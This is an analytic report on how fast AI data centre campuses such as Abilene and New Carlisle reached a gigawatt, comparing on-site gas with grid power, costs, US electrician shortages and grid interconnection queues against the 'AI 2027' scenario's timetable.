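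Mobile turbines may be harder still to find. xAI's contracts make up about 1,140 MW, or 67%, of the order book of Solaris, its main rental supplier, and in April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion more of mobile turbines and related equipment. The turbines xAI secures are unavailable to its competitors. Dean's forecast implies that the US will add 27 GW in 2027. To supply that with mobile turbines, developers would need about fifteen power plants as large as Southaven's was in July 2026.

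## Abilene and New Carlisle: two gigawatt campuses begun in 2024

xAI saved time by moving into empty buildings. Two campuses that other companies began in 2024 show how long a gigawatt takes on bare land. The one in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The developer Crusoe is building it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The other, in New Carlisle, Indiana, belongs to Amazon, which built it for Anthropic.

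Amazon relied on the grid at New Carlisle, while Crusoe added a gas plant beside its buildings at Abilene, which also had a grid connection from the start. New Carlisle passed 1 GW first, in March 2026. Because Abilene had both, this result is weaker evidence about on-site power than Cleanview's description of a race between gas and the grid suggests.

### The two schedules side by side

The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

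| End of | Abilene, IT power | New Carlisle, IT power | Abilene, H100-equivalents | New Carlisle, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0 | 398 MW | 0 | 300,000 |
| September 2025 | 103 MW | 398 MW | 127,000 | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 206 MW | 626 MW | 255,000 | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 206 MW | 910 MW | 255,000 | 686,000 |
| June 2026 | 412 MW | 910 MW | 509,000 | 686,000 |
| September 2026 | 618 MW | 910 MW | 764,000 | 686,000 |
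| November 2026 | 824 MW | 1,037 MW | 1,019,000 | 818,000 |

Land clearing began at New Carlisle on 9 February 2024 and at Abilene on 31 May. Counting from those dates, both sites took about 16 months to reach first power, but Amazon opened seven buildings at once at New Carlisle and Crusoe opened one at Abilene. New Carlisle reached 1 GW of facility power about 25 months after clearing began. Abilene, which needs 1.2 GW for its 824 MW of computers, reached 1 GW after about 29 months if its last two buildings opened on 1 November 2026. Amazon therefore finished its first gigawatt about seven months before Crusoe, and roughly half of that lead came from starting earlier.

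The order changes when the campuses are compared by computing capacity, which is what Dean's forecast counts. Abilene's Nvidia chips do about 57% more work per megawatt than Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene overtook New Carlisle in September 2026, fell behind in October when Amazon opened two more buildings, and led again in November with about four-fifths of New Carlisle's IT power. Newer chips can therefore partly offset a campus's late opening.

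### Abilene, building by building

In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) promised that the first two buildings would have power in the first half of that year and that the other six would be complete by mid-2026. It appears to have kept the first promise, since Crusoe (2025) announced in September 2025 that both buildings had electricity within a year of the start of construction in June 2024. But Oracle only began delivering racks of chips in June 2025, so the buildings had power before they had many computers.

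Other accounts use different start and end dates. Cleanview, which had never measured a faster build, counts 12 months from September 2024, when the walls started going up, to September 2025, when Crusoe announced that the buildings were running. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper on where AI data centres get built, gives 13 months for the first 147 MW. Epoch AI counts from land clearing and gets 16 months for Building 1 and almost 19 for Building 2.

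The next two buildings ran late. Filings with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation give 21 March 2026 as the completion date for Building 3 and for the fit-out of Building 4. In a satellite image taken three days later, both looked finished, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the buildings already in use. On 9 June Crusoe (2026) still listed only two buildings as operational. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come after the visible construction, while engineers were testing systems and installing chips.

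Epoch AI dates the opening of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May, which is hard to reconcile with Crusoe's statement. Oracle's chip deliveries suggest that the opening was gradual. Oracle delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene from June to August, 1.9 times as many as in the previous quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That implies it delivered about 69,000 from March to May. Each building holds about 50,000, so by the end of May Oracle had delivered enough to fill one of the two buildings and part of the other.

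By 10 September 2026 Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. The last two had long been standing. w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* reported in November 2025 that the frame of the eighth was up. In April 2026 Epoch AI moved its estimate for Buildings 7 and 8 from July to November, reasoning that Building 8 looked in March as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 had then needed seven more months. Epoch AI has since dated Building 3 to late May, eight months after September, and the same interval would put Building 8 in late November.

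In September, Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. As of December 2026, 618 MW is Oracle's figure and 824 MW is an estimate. If the estimate is right, the campus opened about four months after the mid-2026 date Crusoe had promised, even with some 7,000 workers on site each day.

OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, but it dropped the expansion in March 2026 and decided to put that capacity at other sites. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft took the land, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Clearing had been under way since November 2025, and Crusoe (2026) expects the first of two new buildings to have power in mid-2027. Epoch AI expects that building to be running in September 2027. The cancellation changed who will use the 900 MW more than whether it gets built, which matters for a scenario that depends on how much computing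 one leading company has.

The companies have responded to reports of delay mostly by pointing to their speed. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors in September that Abilene "continues to deliver at an extraordinary pace" and that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. In March, Crusoe wrote of its "record-setting pace" on the first two buildings. Neither company gave a reason for the later dates.

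### What the gas plant did

Crusoe applied to Texas in August 2024 for a permit to build a 360 MW gas plant at Abilene, and the state approved it six days later, Cleanview reports. In December Crusoe ordered ten small turbines derived from aircraft engines, avoiding a wait of up to seven years for large ones. Five were in place by 26 September 2025, when Building 1 opened, and the plant looked complete in March 2026, about 19 months after the application.

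Building 1 could open without the gas plant because the site already had a 200 MW grid substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. Epoch AI considers the substation large enough for the first two buildings, although it estimates their facility power at about 300 MW. Crusoe's March 2025 announcement included a 1.2 GW grid connection and described the turbines as backup, whereas Epoch AI's earlier description had the campus starting on its own gas plant and connecting to the grid later. The 360 MW plant could never have run the whole 1.2 GW campus. By April 2026 the site was using both grid power and the gas plant.

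A second, 1 GW substation looked nearly finished in January 2026 and finished in July. The gas plant therefore came at most about four months before a full-size grid connection. The extra power doesn't seem to have brought computers online sooner, because Buildings 3 and 4 stood unused for weeks after they and the plant looked complete. But a plant can look complete from above before it works properly, so power problems may still have delayed the buildings.

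In its first winter, the site went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to The Information, as cited by Cleanview. The gas plant was unfinished for much of that period, and the reported faults include cooling, so on-site generation can't be blamed for all the outages. They also show that capacity can be listed as operational while the computers are off. An OpenAI engineer told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap".

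On-site generation avoids the utility's queue, but it needs fuel and air permits, and these have caused clearer delays elsewhere. The developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus secured 400 MW of engines from a Norwegian manufacturer, but as of June 2026 opponents had repeatedly blocked its air permit. If the developer can't get a minor permit, it will have to apply for a major one, which Cleanview expects to take years. In New Mexico, the state land office blocked a gas pipeline for another Stargate site.

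Abilene's six-day permit may also be hard to repeat in Texas. A state freeze on permits could push Chevron's decision on a gas-powered data centre for Microsoft into 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision*). Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of gas capacity that developers plan to build specifically for data centres, almost three times Dean's figure for all AI data centres worldwide at the end of 2027.

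### New Carlisle

Amazon had seven buildings running at New Carlisle by 23 June 2025, just over 16 months after clearing began. Cleanview puts their capacity at 500 MW and Epoch AI at 398 MW. The two figures agree if Cleanview is counting facility power. Four more buildings opened in December 2025 and five in March 2026, which took the site past 1 GW of facility power. Epoch AI estimates another two opened in October.

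As at Abilene, the most impressive build times are measured from a late start date. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running seven months later, but crews had been clearing land since February 2024. The chips that Amazon advertises for Anthropic are also not all in Indiana. Anthropic was using a million of them in October 2025, but Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reports that Amazon had spread the project over three states. The head of Amazon's cloud business put the number in Indiana at about 500,000.

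Amazon began planning well before February 2024. WhatJobs' *Inside Amazon's Indiana AI Megaproject*, an article on a recruitment website, dates the search for land to late 2022 and the first site visits to spring 2023. If that is right, Amazon took more than three years to reach 1 GW after it began looking for land.

Amazon shortened the process by overlapping permitting and site work. Officials also fast-tracked the project, according to Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*. For the next phase, crews had begun preparing a site for 14 more buildings by February 2026, when its outlines were visible. The air permit filing that Epoch AI uses for those buildings' capacity was not made until May.

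Water has probably limited operations at both campuses less than power has. Amazon cools New Carlisle mainly with outside air. A press report quoted in OODA Loop's *At Amazon’s Biggest Data Center, Everything Is Supersized for A.I* puts the campus's water use at "millions of gallons" a year, a vague figure that could be as little as a few dozen American homes use. Abilene recirculates its cooling water in a closed loop, so little evaporates. These accounts cover only cooling in the finished buildings, not any draining of wet ground or filling of wetlands during construction.

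The next phase will come too late for AI 2027's schedule. Epoch AI expects its 14 buildings to open in March 2028, 22 months after their foundations appeared, because the first 16 took that long from a similar stage. The site would then have 1,925 MW of IT power. Amazon would miss Dean's date of December 2027 by three months, even though it already has the land, the crews and a working campus next door.

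### How far off the outside estimates can be

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power on 17 April 2026, with four buildings running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which corresponds to about 0.3 GW of facility power and two buildings. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI halved its figure the same day and moved the 0.6 GW milestone from 1 April to late May.

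Epoch AI had already made a similar mistake in November 2025, when it judged from a September image that Buildings 1 and 2 were both likely to be fully operational. It later moved Building 2's date to 24 December. The revisions for Buildings 2, 7 and 8 all moved dates later. Testing the systems and filling the racks, which satellite images can't show, took longer at Abilene than Epoch AI assumed.

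The same bias could affect New Carlisle. Amazon's buildings have no large outdoor chillers to count, and several opening dates are estimated from how long earlier buildings took. Epoch AI's notes on the newest phase also conflict, with one describing foundations visible in May 2026 and another describing land still bare on 3 June. The best check is the cloud chief's figure of 500,000 chips, which fits the first seven buildings but doesn't cover the later ones.

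A seven-week error in Epoch AI's dates would not erase New Carlisle's lead over Abilene. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene opened seven weeks later than Epoch AI first estimated. If the New Carlisle buildings that Epoch AI dates to 23 March 2026 opened equally late, Amazon would have reached 1 GW there in mid-May, still more than five months ahead of Abilene.

### What a gigawatt costs with and without gas

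Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centres cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. Cleanview compares this with $9 to $11 billion for a typical "powered shell", a finished building without chips, and concludes that on-site power is very expensive. Other publicly available figures make that conclusion less certain.

| Figure | Cost per GW | What it covers |
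|---|---|---|
| Lochmiller's estimate | $19.2 billion | Crusoe's data centres with gas plants |
| Typical powered shell | $9–11 billion | Building without chips or a gas plant |
| Abilene joint venture | $12.5 billion | $15 billion of funding for 1.2 GW |
| Abilene state filings | $6.6 billion | $292 million for one building and $384 million for another's fit-out, for 103 MW of IT power |
| New Carlisle announcement | $5 billion | $11 billion for a planned 2.2 GW |
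| Epoch AI, both sites | about $38 billion | Total capital cost per GW of IT power, chips included |

The cost per gigawatt depends heavily on whether one counts facility power or IT power. In May 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced the $15 billion joint venture to fund Abilene, which works out to $12.5 billion per gigawatt for 1.2 GW of facility power, or $18.2 billion per gigawatt for 824 MW of IT power. The second figure is close to Lochmiller's. If Lochmiller was counting IT power and Cleanview's range counts facility power, much of the difference between them comes from the units. A 360 MW plant alone would also be unlikely to double the cost of a 1.2 GW campus.

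New Carlisle's $5 billion is not a reliable price for building with grid power, because the investment and the planned size may come from different stages of the project. Cleanview's own example of a cheaper grid-connected site is an Amazon partner's planned project in Texas, at less than half of Lochmiller's figure. Epoch AI's estimates can't be used to compare costs at the two sites, because they give the same cost per gigawatt for both and so seem to apply a standard rate.

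Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs a 100 MW data centre about $550 million over its life, or $5.5 billion for a gigawatt if the cost scales evenly. If on-site gas does add $8 to $10 billion per gigawatt, the plant would have to bring the opening forward by about 18 to 22 months to pay for itself. This calculation leaves out fuel, the grid electricity the owner no longer buys and the plant's later value as backup. A developer facing a four-year wait for the grid could easily justify the expense. At Abilene, the plant was ready at most four months before the large substation, so the time saved could not have justified a premium of that size.

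### Did the grid beat gas?

New Carlisle shows that a developer can build a gigawatt campus in about two years without generating its own power, but most developers may not be able to get the grid connection this requires. Amazon may have started looking for a site in 2022, and Cleanview writes that waits for a connection in Northern Virginia have since grown from two years to as much as seven.

The two projects differed in too many other ways to attribute Amazon's lead to the grid. Crusoe had never built a large data centre before Abilene, while Amazon had years of experience. Abilene's Nvidia chips need liquid cooling, which involves installing and testing more equipment than New Carlisle's air cooling. The delay at Buildings 3 and 4 may have had nothing to do with electricity.

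xAI ran Colossus 2 on gas turbines alone, and the site passed 1 GW of facility power after 13 to 15.5 months, compared with about 25 at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene. An existing building and a permit exemption helped, but the project still shows that on-site power can be much faster when a developer gets the turbines and is willing to take the legal risk.

A clearer test of on-site power is under way in Shackelford County, just across the county line from Abilene, where another developer, Vantage, is building a 2 GW campus for OpenAI. Oracle is again supplying the chips. Epoch AI lists on-site gas as the campus's only source of power, and Cleanview reports an order for more than 670 engines. Construction began in the third quarter of 2025, and Vantage planned to hand over the first building in late 2026. The campus has no grid connection to fall back on if the engines are late or unreliable.

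Crusoe now uses both approaches. Its new Microsoft campus in Abilene will have an on-site power plant. Its campus in Childress, Texas, which Crusoe (2026) announced in July, will have 1 GW of grid power, supported by solar panels and batteries.

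## Electricians and other skilled trades in the United States

About 7,000 people worked on site each day at Crusoe's Abilene campus, many of them electricians. Data centre builders find electricians harder to hire than any other trade. Ben Burgett, who runs data centre work at Gray Construction, told the property news site Bisnow that electricians are the "longest pole of a tent on every project", meaning that they determine how fast everyone else can work.

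### Why the number of workers peaks late

Much of a data centre's value is in its electrical equipment. Electricians have to wire the site from a high-voltage line through transformers, switchgear and backup systems to every rack of computers. A rack of AI chips draws 40 to 50 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 in an older data centre, according to *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Air can't carry away that much heat, so pipefitters and cooling technicians also have to weld and connect pipes that bring liquid to the servers. Electrical work makes up 45 to 70% of construction costs, according to the electricians' union IBEW, cited in Fore (2026), *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat*. That share presumably includes expensive equipment, so it doesn't mean that half the workers are electricians.

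Most electricians and other skilled tradespeople can't start until the building has a roof. Classet, a company that writes about construction staffing, describes a crew that stays small during groundwork, grows as the steel goes up and peaks when electricians, pipefitters and duct installers all work inside at once. Classet looked for a major builder's published figures on crew size at each stage and found none.

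*The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn't Power, It's People* (YazdanPanah, 2026) estimates that a typical 64 MW data center building takes 1.1 million hours of work over 20 months. The work needs about 317 full-time workers on average and about 750 at the peak. The paper compares the average and peak crews with the workers available in a Midwestern region. For an average crew of 300, the region was short only of structural ironworkers and insulation workers. For the peak crew, it was also short of electricians, pipefitters, sheet metal workers and several other trades.

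A developer may therefore discover a shortage of skilled workers late, after paying for the shell and ordering the chips. Designs often change at the same stage, because a new generation of chips can need different cooling. ThinkSet's *The Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026), an article from a consultancy's magazine, warns that these changes add work just when contractors have no workers to spare.

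### Abilene's travelling workforce

In January 2025 the Abilene data center site had just over 1,000 construction workers, according to Crusoe figures in Advisor Perspectives (2025). By late July it had 2,785, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, partly because Crusoe had expanded the project from two buildings to eight. More than 1,200 of them worked for the electrical contractor Rosendin, which expected to need at most 1,600. Bernstein (2026) reports in *Crusoe Energy's West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* that Rosendin ended up with about 1,800. Its workers in West Texas came from 37 states.

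| Project | Size | Workers | Workers per 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single building, estimated peak | 64 MW | 750 | 1,170 |
| Abilene, all trades | 1,200 MW | about 7,000 | 580 |
| Abilene, Rosendin's peak | 1,200 MW | about 1,800 | 150 |
| OpenAI's 2024 proposal for a very large campus | 5,000 MW | 14,000 | 280 |

A large campus needs fewer people per megawatt at any one time because crews can move from building to building. At Abilene, the crew that finished the first data hall moved to the third, and the second crew moved to the fourth. OpenAI's proposal still looks low, at half of Abilene's rate, unless OpenAI assumed a slower build. YazdanPanah cites a general range of 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt at the peak. At those rates, Abilene would have had at most 2,400 workers, about a third of the actual number.

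Crusoe's contractors attracted people from so far away partly by paying more. Scotty Wristen, a local electrical contractor, told The Texas Tribune that electricians at the data centre earn $35 an hour plus overtime and a daily allowance, while he can afford only $20 an hour. In northern Virginia, which has far more data centres, fully trained union electricians earn about $59.50 an hour, Fore reports. Some data centre electricians make more than $150,000 a year, according to the Butler Eagle.

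The workers also needed housing. Abilene was already short of more than 5,000 homes in April 2023, and about 6,000 workers have since moved there to build the campus, according to KACU's *Community organizers want more done to address Abilene housing shortage* (2026). *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) found that motels and caravan parks filled up and some workers slept in their cars. Estimates of the effect on rents vary widely. *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) cites Zillow figures showing that rents rose nearly 50% in a year, to almost $2,600 a month. CoStar's *Abilene, Texas, posts second-fastest apartment rent growth in US* (2026) puts the rise in asking rents for apartments at 14%, still the second-fastest in the country.

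The city approved more caravan parks in the summer of 2025, about a year after construction began, and has since sped up approvals for new housing, according to KTTZ (2026). Developers of remote sites can avoid part of this delay by paying for a workers' camp. Target Hospitality is building camps in Texas and Nevada, and its construction clients typically give workers free housing and meals there. But the camp has to be ready before the workforce peaks, which adds a task to the schedule.

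Two electricians at Abilene told TIME (2026) that safety practices there were unusually lax and that the site sometimes had no working handwashing stations. A delivery driver is suing the main contractor, DPR, over an injury. These allegations come from three people on a site of thousands, but ThinkSet also warns that accidents are more likely when contractors assemble large, inexperienced crews in a hurry.

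### How many electricians there are

The US had about 821,000 electricians in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Most train through an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year. An apprentice who started in April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out, would qualify between April 2029 and April 2030, well after the scenario needs its data centres.

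Apprentices do useful work long before they qualify. Wristen hires teenagers straight from school and says the costly mistakes mostly stop after four or five months. But a data centre is a harder place to learn than a house, and CSIS notes that licensing rules allow only fully trained electricians to work on live equipment.

Estimates of how many electricians leave the trade each year range from 10,000 to about 65,000. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the electricians' union, writes that 10,000 retire or change careers each year and only 7,000 join. Fore puts retirements alone at 20,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 72,700 job openings a year until 2035. About 7,600 of these come from growth, and the other 65,000 or so replace people who retire, change occupation or stop working.

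Official figures show the number of electricians growing slowly, from 818,700 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine, *New York Employment Trends*) to 821,000 a year later. The union branch's figures would mean that the number is shrinking by 3,000 a year.

Applications for commercial electrical apprenticeships rose from about 70,000 in 2022 to 120,000 in 2024, far more than the number of places, according to figures from the National Electrical Contractors Association that Fore cites. A shortage of teachers helps explain the lack of places, and the data centre boom makes it harder to recruit them. CSIS finds that an electrician with data centre experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 on site but often only $50,000 to $70,000 as an instructor.

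Given enough time, training can still expand a local workforce a lot. Membership of the union branch covering the Washington area has doubled since 2018, to more than 14,700 electricians.

### Electricians for 10, 20 and 27 GW

CSIS estimates that building each megawatt of AI data centre takes about five worker-years across all trades, including 0.9 worker-years (about 1,800 hours) for electricians. It based the electricians' share on official data for non-residential building in general, so that share is probably too low for a data centre.

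By May 2025, workers at Abilene had spent about 2.75 million hours on the first two buildings, which need about 300 MW of facility power. That is about 9,200 hours per megawatt, or 4.6 years of full-time work, close to CSIS's estimate for all trades. But the electrical contractor Rosendin employed about 43% of the people on site that July. If its workers put in the same share of the hours, each megawatt took about 4,000 hours of electrical work, more than twice CSIS's estimate. That figure may be too high because not everyone at Rosendin is an electrician, but it also leaves out the months of work that remained on the two buildings after May.

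The table uses both rates and an assumed 2,000 working hours a year per electrician. The last row covers the 27 GW that Dean's forecast implies the US will add in 2027, treated here as facility power.

| Added in one year | Electricians at 1,800 hours per MW | Electricians at 4,000 hours per MW | Share of all US electricians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 9,000 | 20,000 | 1.1–2.4% |
| 20 GW | 18,000 | 40,000 | 2.2–4.9% |
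| 27 GW | 24,300 | 54,000 | 3.0–6.6% |

The US therefore has enough electricians to wire even 27 GW in a year, if a few percent of them leave other work to do it. If every site peaked at once, YazdanPanah's ratio of peak to average crew would raise the yearly average of 54,000 to about 128,000, or 16% of all electricians. Sites peak at different times, so the actual number would be much lower.

The speed of the increase is a bigger problem than the total. Going from 11 GW in 2026 to 27 GW in 2027, as Dean's forecast implies, would require another 14,000 to 32,000 electricians within a year. At the projected growth rate, the trade would take two to four years to add that many. Nearly all of them would have to come from other jobs.

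Finding enough electricians is even harder when data centres are concentrated in one state. Texas has about 71,000 electricians. If it hosted a third of the 27 GW, its data centres would need between 11 and 25% of them, or many electricians willing to travel from other states.

CSIS assumes that building new generation takes six worker-years per megawatt, more than building the data centre itself. A developer who builds a power plant to avoid the grid queue may therefore need more than twice as many workers as for the data centre alone. Utilities are also hiring, and Goldman Sachs estimates that the US power sector will need about 510,000 more workers by 2030, according to Shale Magazine.

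### What OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have said and paid for

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calls the lack of electricians the biggest problem slowing the company's US data centres. Some of its electricians commute from 75 miles away. In a policy report that Fore quotes, Google has warned that a shortage of electricians could limit how much AI infrastructure the US can build.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI's expansion alone would employ 20% of the current skilled-trades workforce (Washington Post, *The skilled trade shortage*, 2026). For electricians, that would be about 164,000 people, enough to wire about 80 GW a year even at Abilene's rate. That is more than Dean's 2027 total for the whole world. Lehane's figure is plausible only if it includes power plants and other supporting work, or adds up jobs over many years.

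Smith's estimate that the US may need half a million new electricians over the next decade is much less alarming than it sounds. The official projection is 72,700 openings a year, or 727,000 over ten years, mostly to replace people who leave. If Smith's half million includes replacements, it is less than the number of openings already projected.

Technology companies have spent little on training compared with what they spend on buildings. In 2025 Google pledged $15 million and partnered with the Electrical Training Alliance to train more electrical workers. CSIS estimates that one specialised training centre costs $5 to $10 million, so the pledge would pay for three at most. Meta has started a training scheme with the property company CBRE, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck*. OpenAI and Microsoft each reached a training deal with the building trades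 unions in 2026, according to AI Home Building, an anonymous website. Few of the new apprentices could qualify before 2029, so until then the companies can only compete for existing electricians.

### How real is the shortage?

The most quoted figures cover the whole construction industry. It needs 349,000 more workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027, according to *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (2026), a press release from the trade group Associated Builders and Contractors. The group bases its model on how employment has followed construction spending. Each extra $1 billion of spending adds about 3,450 workers, and the model also accounts for job openings, unemployment and retirements, according to Roofing Contractor.

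The group's economist told Fortune (2026) that most of the 2026 figure comes from retirements. The estimate has fallen during the AI boom, from more than half a million in both 2023 and 2024 to 439,000 in 2025 and 349,000 in 2026, according to Construction Dive's *Construction’s new worker demand drops to 350,000 in 2026*. In early 2025 the group had forecast 499,000 for 2026 (Raffetto, 2025, *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers by 2025*). Growth in data centres didn't make up for weak spending elsewhere. That weakness should free some workers for data centres, although those from other trades, such as roofers, can't replace electricians.

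Some articles report ordinary job openings as a shortage. Bisnow writes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicts a shortage of more than 81,000 electricians a year, but the 81,000 in the bureau's earlier projection was the number of job openings, most of which employers fill in a normal year.

Many of the organisations that report a labour shortage would benefit from the usual remedies. Contractors' associations want more visas for construction workers, and the union wants more members and higher pay. YazdanPanah's firm sells software for measuring local labour supply. These interests don't make the reports false, but surveys of contractors deserve less weight than records of construction delays.

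The Associated General Contractors of America, another trade group, surveys construction firms every year. In its 2025 survey, 92% of firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified workers, and 45% reported that shortages of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects. In the 2026 survey, about 58% of firms nationally reported more competition for workers because of data centres, and nearly half felt pressure to raise wages (Hansen, 2026, *Data centers dominate Georgia construction, creating new labor pressures*). Georgia had more data centre construction than any other state in mid-2026. A third of the firms that answered there reported the same problems, but only about six answered, which is too few to show what is happening in the state.

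### Who ends up waiting

Gene Lantrip, a homebuilder in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that houses now take two months longer to build than before the data centres came. His electrical subcontractor lost two lead workers and several helpers to the data centre campus. Wristen lost five workers, some of whom he had employed for years. Lantrip is one builder in the city with the largest project, so his two-month delay cannot be generalised to Texas as a whole. But his account fits the pay gap, since electricians left housebuilding for the data centre.

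A data-centre developer has a strong financial reason to keep outbidding other employers for electricians. Paying $15 an hour more for 4,000 hours of labour per megawatt costs about $60 million per gigawatt. The estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues implies that a year's delay costs a gigawatt site about $5.5 billion, or $15 million a day. The higher wage pays for itself if the site opens four days sooner. Hospitals, water works and ordinary builders can rarely justify higher wages this way.

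Build times in 2025 also suggest that data centres usually win this competition. SynMax found in its satellite study that builders had become about five months faster and that location had largely stopped affecting their speed. If local labour shortages were seriously slowing data centres, sites in remote areas should have fallen behind. However, the data mostly cover projects planned for 2025, when the US needed far fewer electricians than Dean's forecast implies it will need in 2027.

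The main evidence on the other side is a Bloomberg report that Oracle had moved the completion of some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labour shortages. Fore writes that Oracle disputed the report and told Fortune that its projects were "on schedule and on plan". Both accounts could be true if Oracle had already changed the plan. A delay to 2028 would put that capacity outside *AI 2027*'s timetable, but the public evidence doesn't show how much of any delay was due to labour.

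The evidence from Abilene is inconclusive. The last buildings there ran late, but Rosendin told ENR in 2025 that it had not struggled to fill its crews. Bernstein describes equipment waiting on site for electricians to install it. The equipment may have waited because it arrived early or because there were too few electricians, although Rosendin presents the wait as good planning.

Experienced managers may be harder to replace than electricians. ThinkSet lists site superintendents and the managers who oversee final testing among the hardest jobs to fill. Rosendin alone assigned 180 supervisors to Abilene. When a change of equipment there threatened a delay of 154 days, 84 office staff worked on the changes and the contractors cut the delay to 28 days. A developer can't easily get that kind of experience by paying overtime. The delay to Abilene's third and fourth buildings seems to have come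 during testing and chip installation, but neither Crusoe nor Oracle has blamed a lack of supervisors.

### Building with fewer people on site

Builders can move some of the work to factories. Rosendin's subsidiary made 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure as modules that arrived ready to connect. DPR used only four types of wall panel, made off site, and put up 15 to 20 a day. Each of the first two buildings was enclosed within eight weeks, so electricians could start work inside much sooner.

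Even so, Rosendin needed more people than it had expected. The hours worked at Abilene already reflect a good deal of factory work, so a less organised developer would probably need more than 4,000 hours of electrical work per megawatt. Making modules also takes workers, although a factory can train them for one repeated task and doesn't have to house them beside a remote building site. Late equipment is another limit. At Nebius's campus in New Jersey, it delayed the fit-out after the prefabricated shell had gone up quickly.

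Meta has gone furthest in avoiding ordinary construction. In 2025 it put chips and prefabricated power and cooling equipment in large fabric tents while crews were still working on the permanent buildings. Crews began clearing the land on 27 April, and the first tents were up eight weeks later. This was the fastest project in SynMax's 2025 data, but Meta's 11 projects as a group were slower than the industry average. SynMax also considers the tents riskier to operate and leaves them out of its typical build times.

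A tent saves the time and labour of building a shell. It saves much less electrical work, because the chips inside need the same power and cooling. Tents therefore help most when a developer has chips, power and electricians but no building.

Immigration could add trained workers faster than apprenticeships can. CSIS recommends it as a short-term measure, along with courses that help electricians trained abroad get a US licence. But ThinkSet reports that immigration enforcement is reducing a traditional source of construction labour. The trade groups want the government to expand H-2B visas for temporary workers.

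Since November 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licences. This helps Texas but leaves fewer electricians in the states they move from.

So far, robots have mainly helped check the work. Autonomous scanners can compare a half-finished building with its digital plans, and AI tools can search a schedule for likely delays. ThinkSet expects these tools to let smaller management teams run larger projects, but the sites still need experienced supervisors and people to install the cables.

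An AI like the one that guides factory builders in *AI 2027* could make new apprentices useful sooner. But it appears in the scenario only in 2028, too late for the data centres needed in 2027. Work on live equipment would also still need a licensed electrician unless states changed their rules.

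## Waiting for a grid connection in Northern Virginia and Texas

A site with enough electricians may still have to wait for a grid connection. The wait averages four years across the US but varies widely by region. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, it averages seven years. In Texas, developers have asked for about five times as much power as the state has ever used at once.

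### What happens after a developer asks for 500 MW

The wait runs from the developer's first request to the day the utility can deliver the contracted power.

| Step | What happens | Effect of other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The developer pays for a study and shows that it has money and control of the site | None |
| Load study | Engineers model the grid with another 500 MW and look for overloaded lines and unstable voltages | Large, because the model includes other projects in the queue |
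| Upgrade plan | The utility lists the lines, transformers and substations it must add | Large, because several projects may need the same upgrade |
| Cost agreement | The two sides settle who pays, and the developer posts security | Large, if projects share the cost |
| Permits | Regulators and local governments rule on the new lines and substations | Small |
| Construction | The utility orders equipment and builds | Moderate, because projects compete for transformers and crews |

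Suppose three developers each ask for 500 MW near the same substation, and the study finds that they need a new $600 million line. Each owes $200 million. If one withdraws, the other two owe $300 million each, and if the higher cost makes a second withdraw, the last owes the full $600 million. The remaining projects might instead need only a cheaper upgrade. Either way, engineers have to repeat the study, because it assumed 1,500 MW of new demand.

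The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state, used to study connection requests one at a time. According to ERCOT (2026), each large project it added could invalidate the studies of projects further along, and the restudies were costly and delayed everyone affected.

Most of the evidence on withdrawals comes from power plants. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari, 2026) found that plant developers withdraw in bursts in all seven regional grids it examined. Two grid operators, MISO and SPP, have told regulators that late withdrawals cause cascading restudies. Heidari also cites average upgrade costs of $373 per kilowatt for withdrawn projects, about five times the $73 for completed ones.

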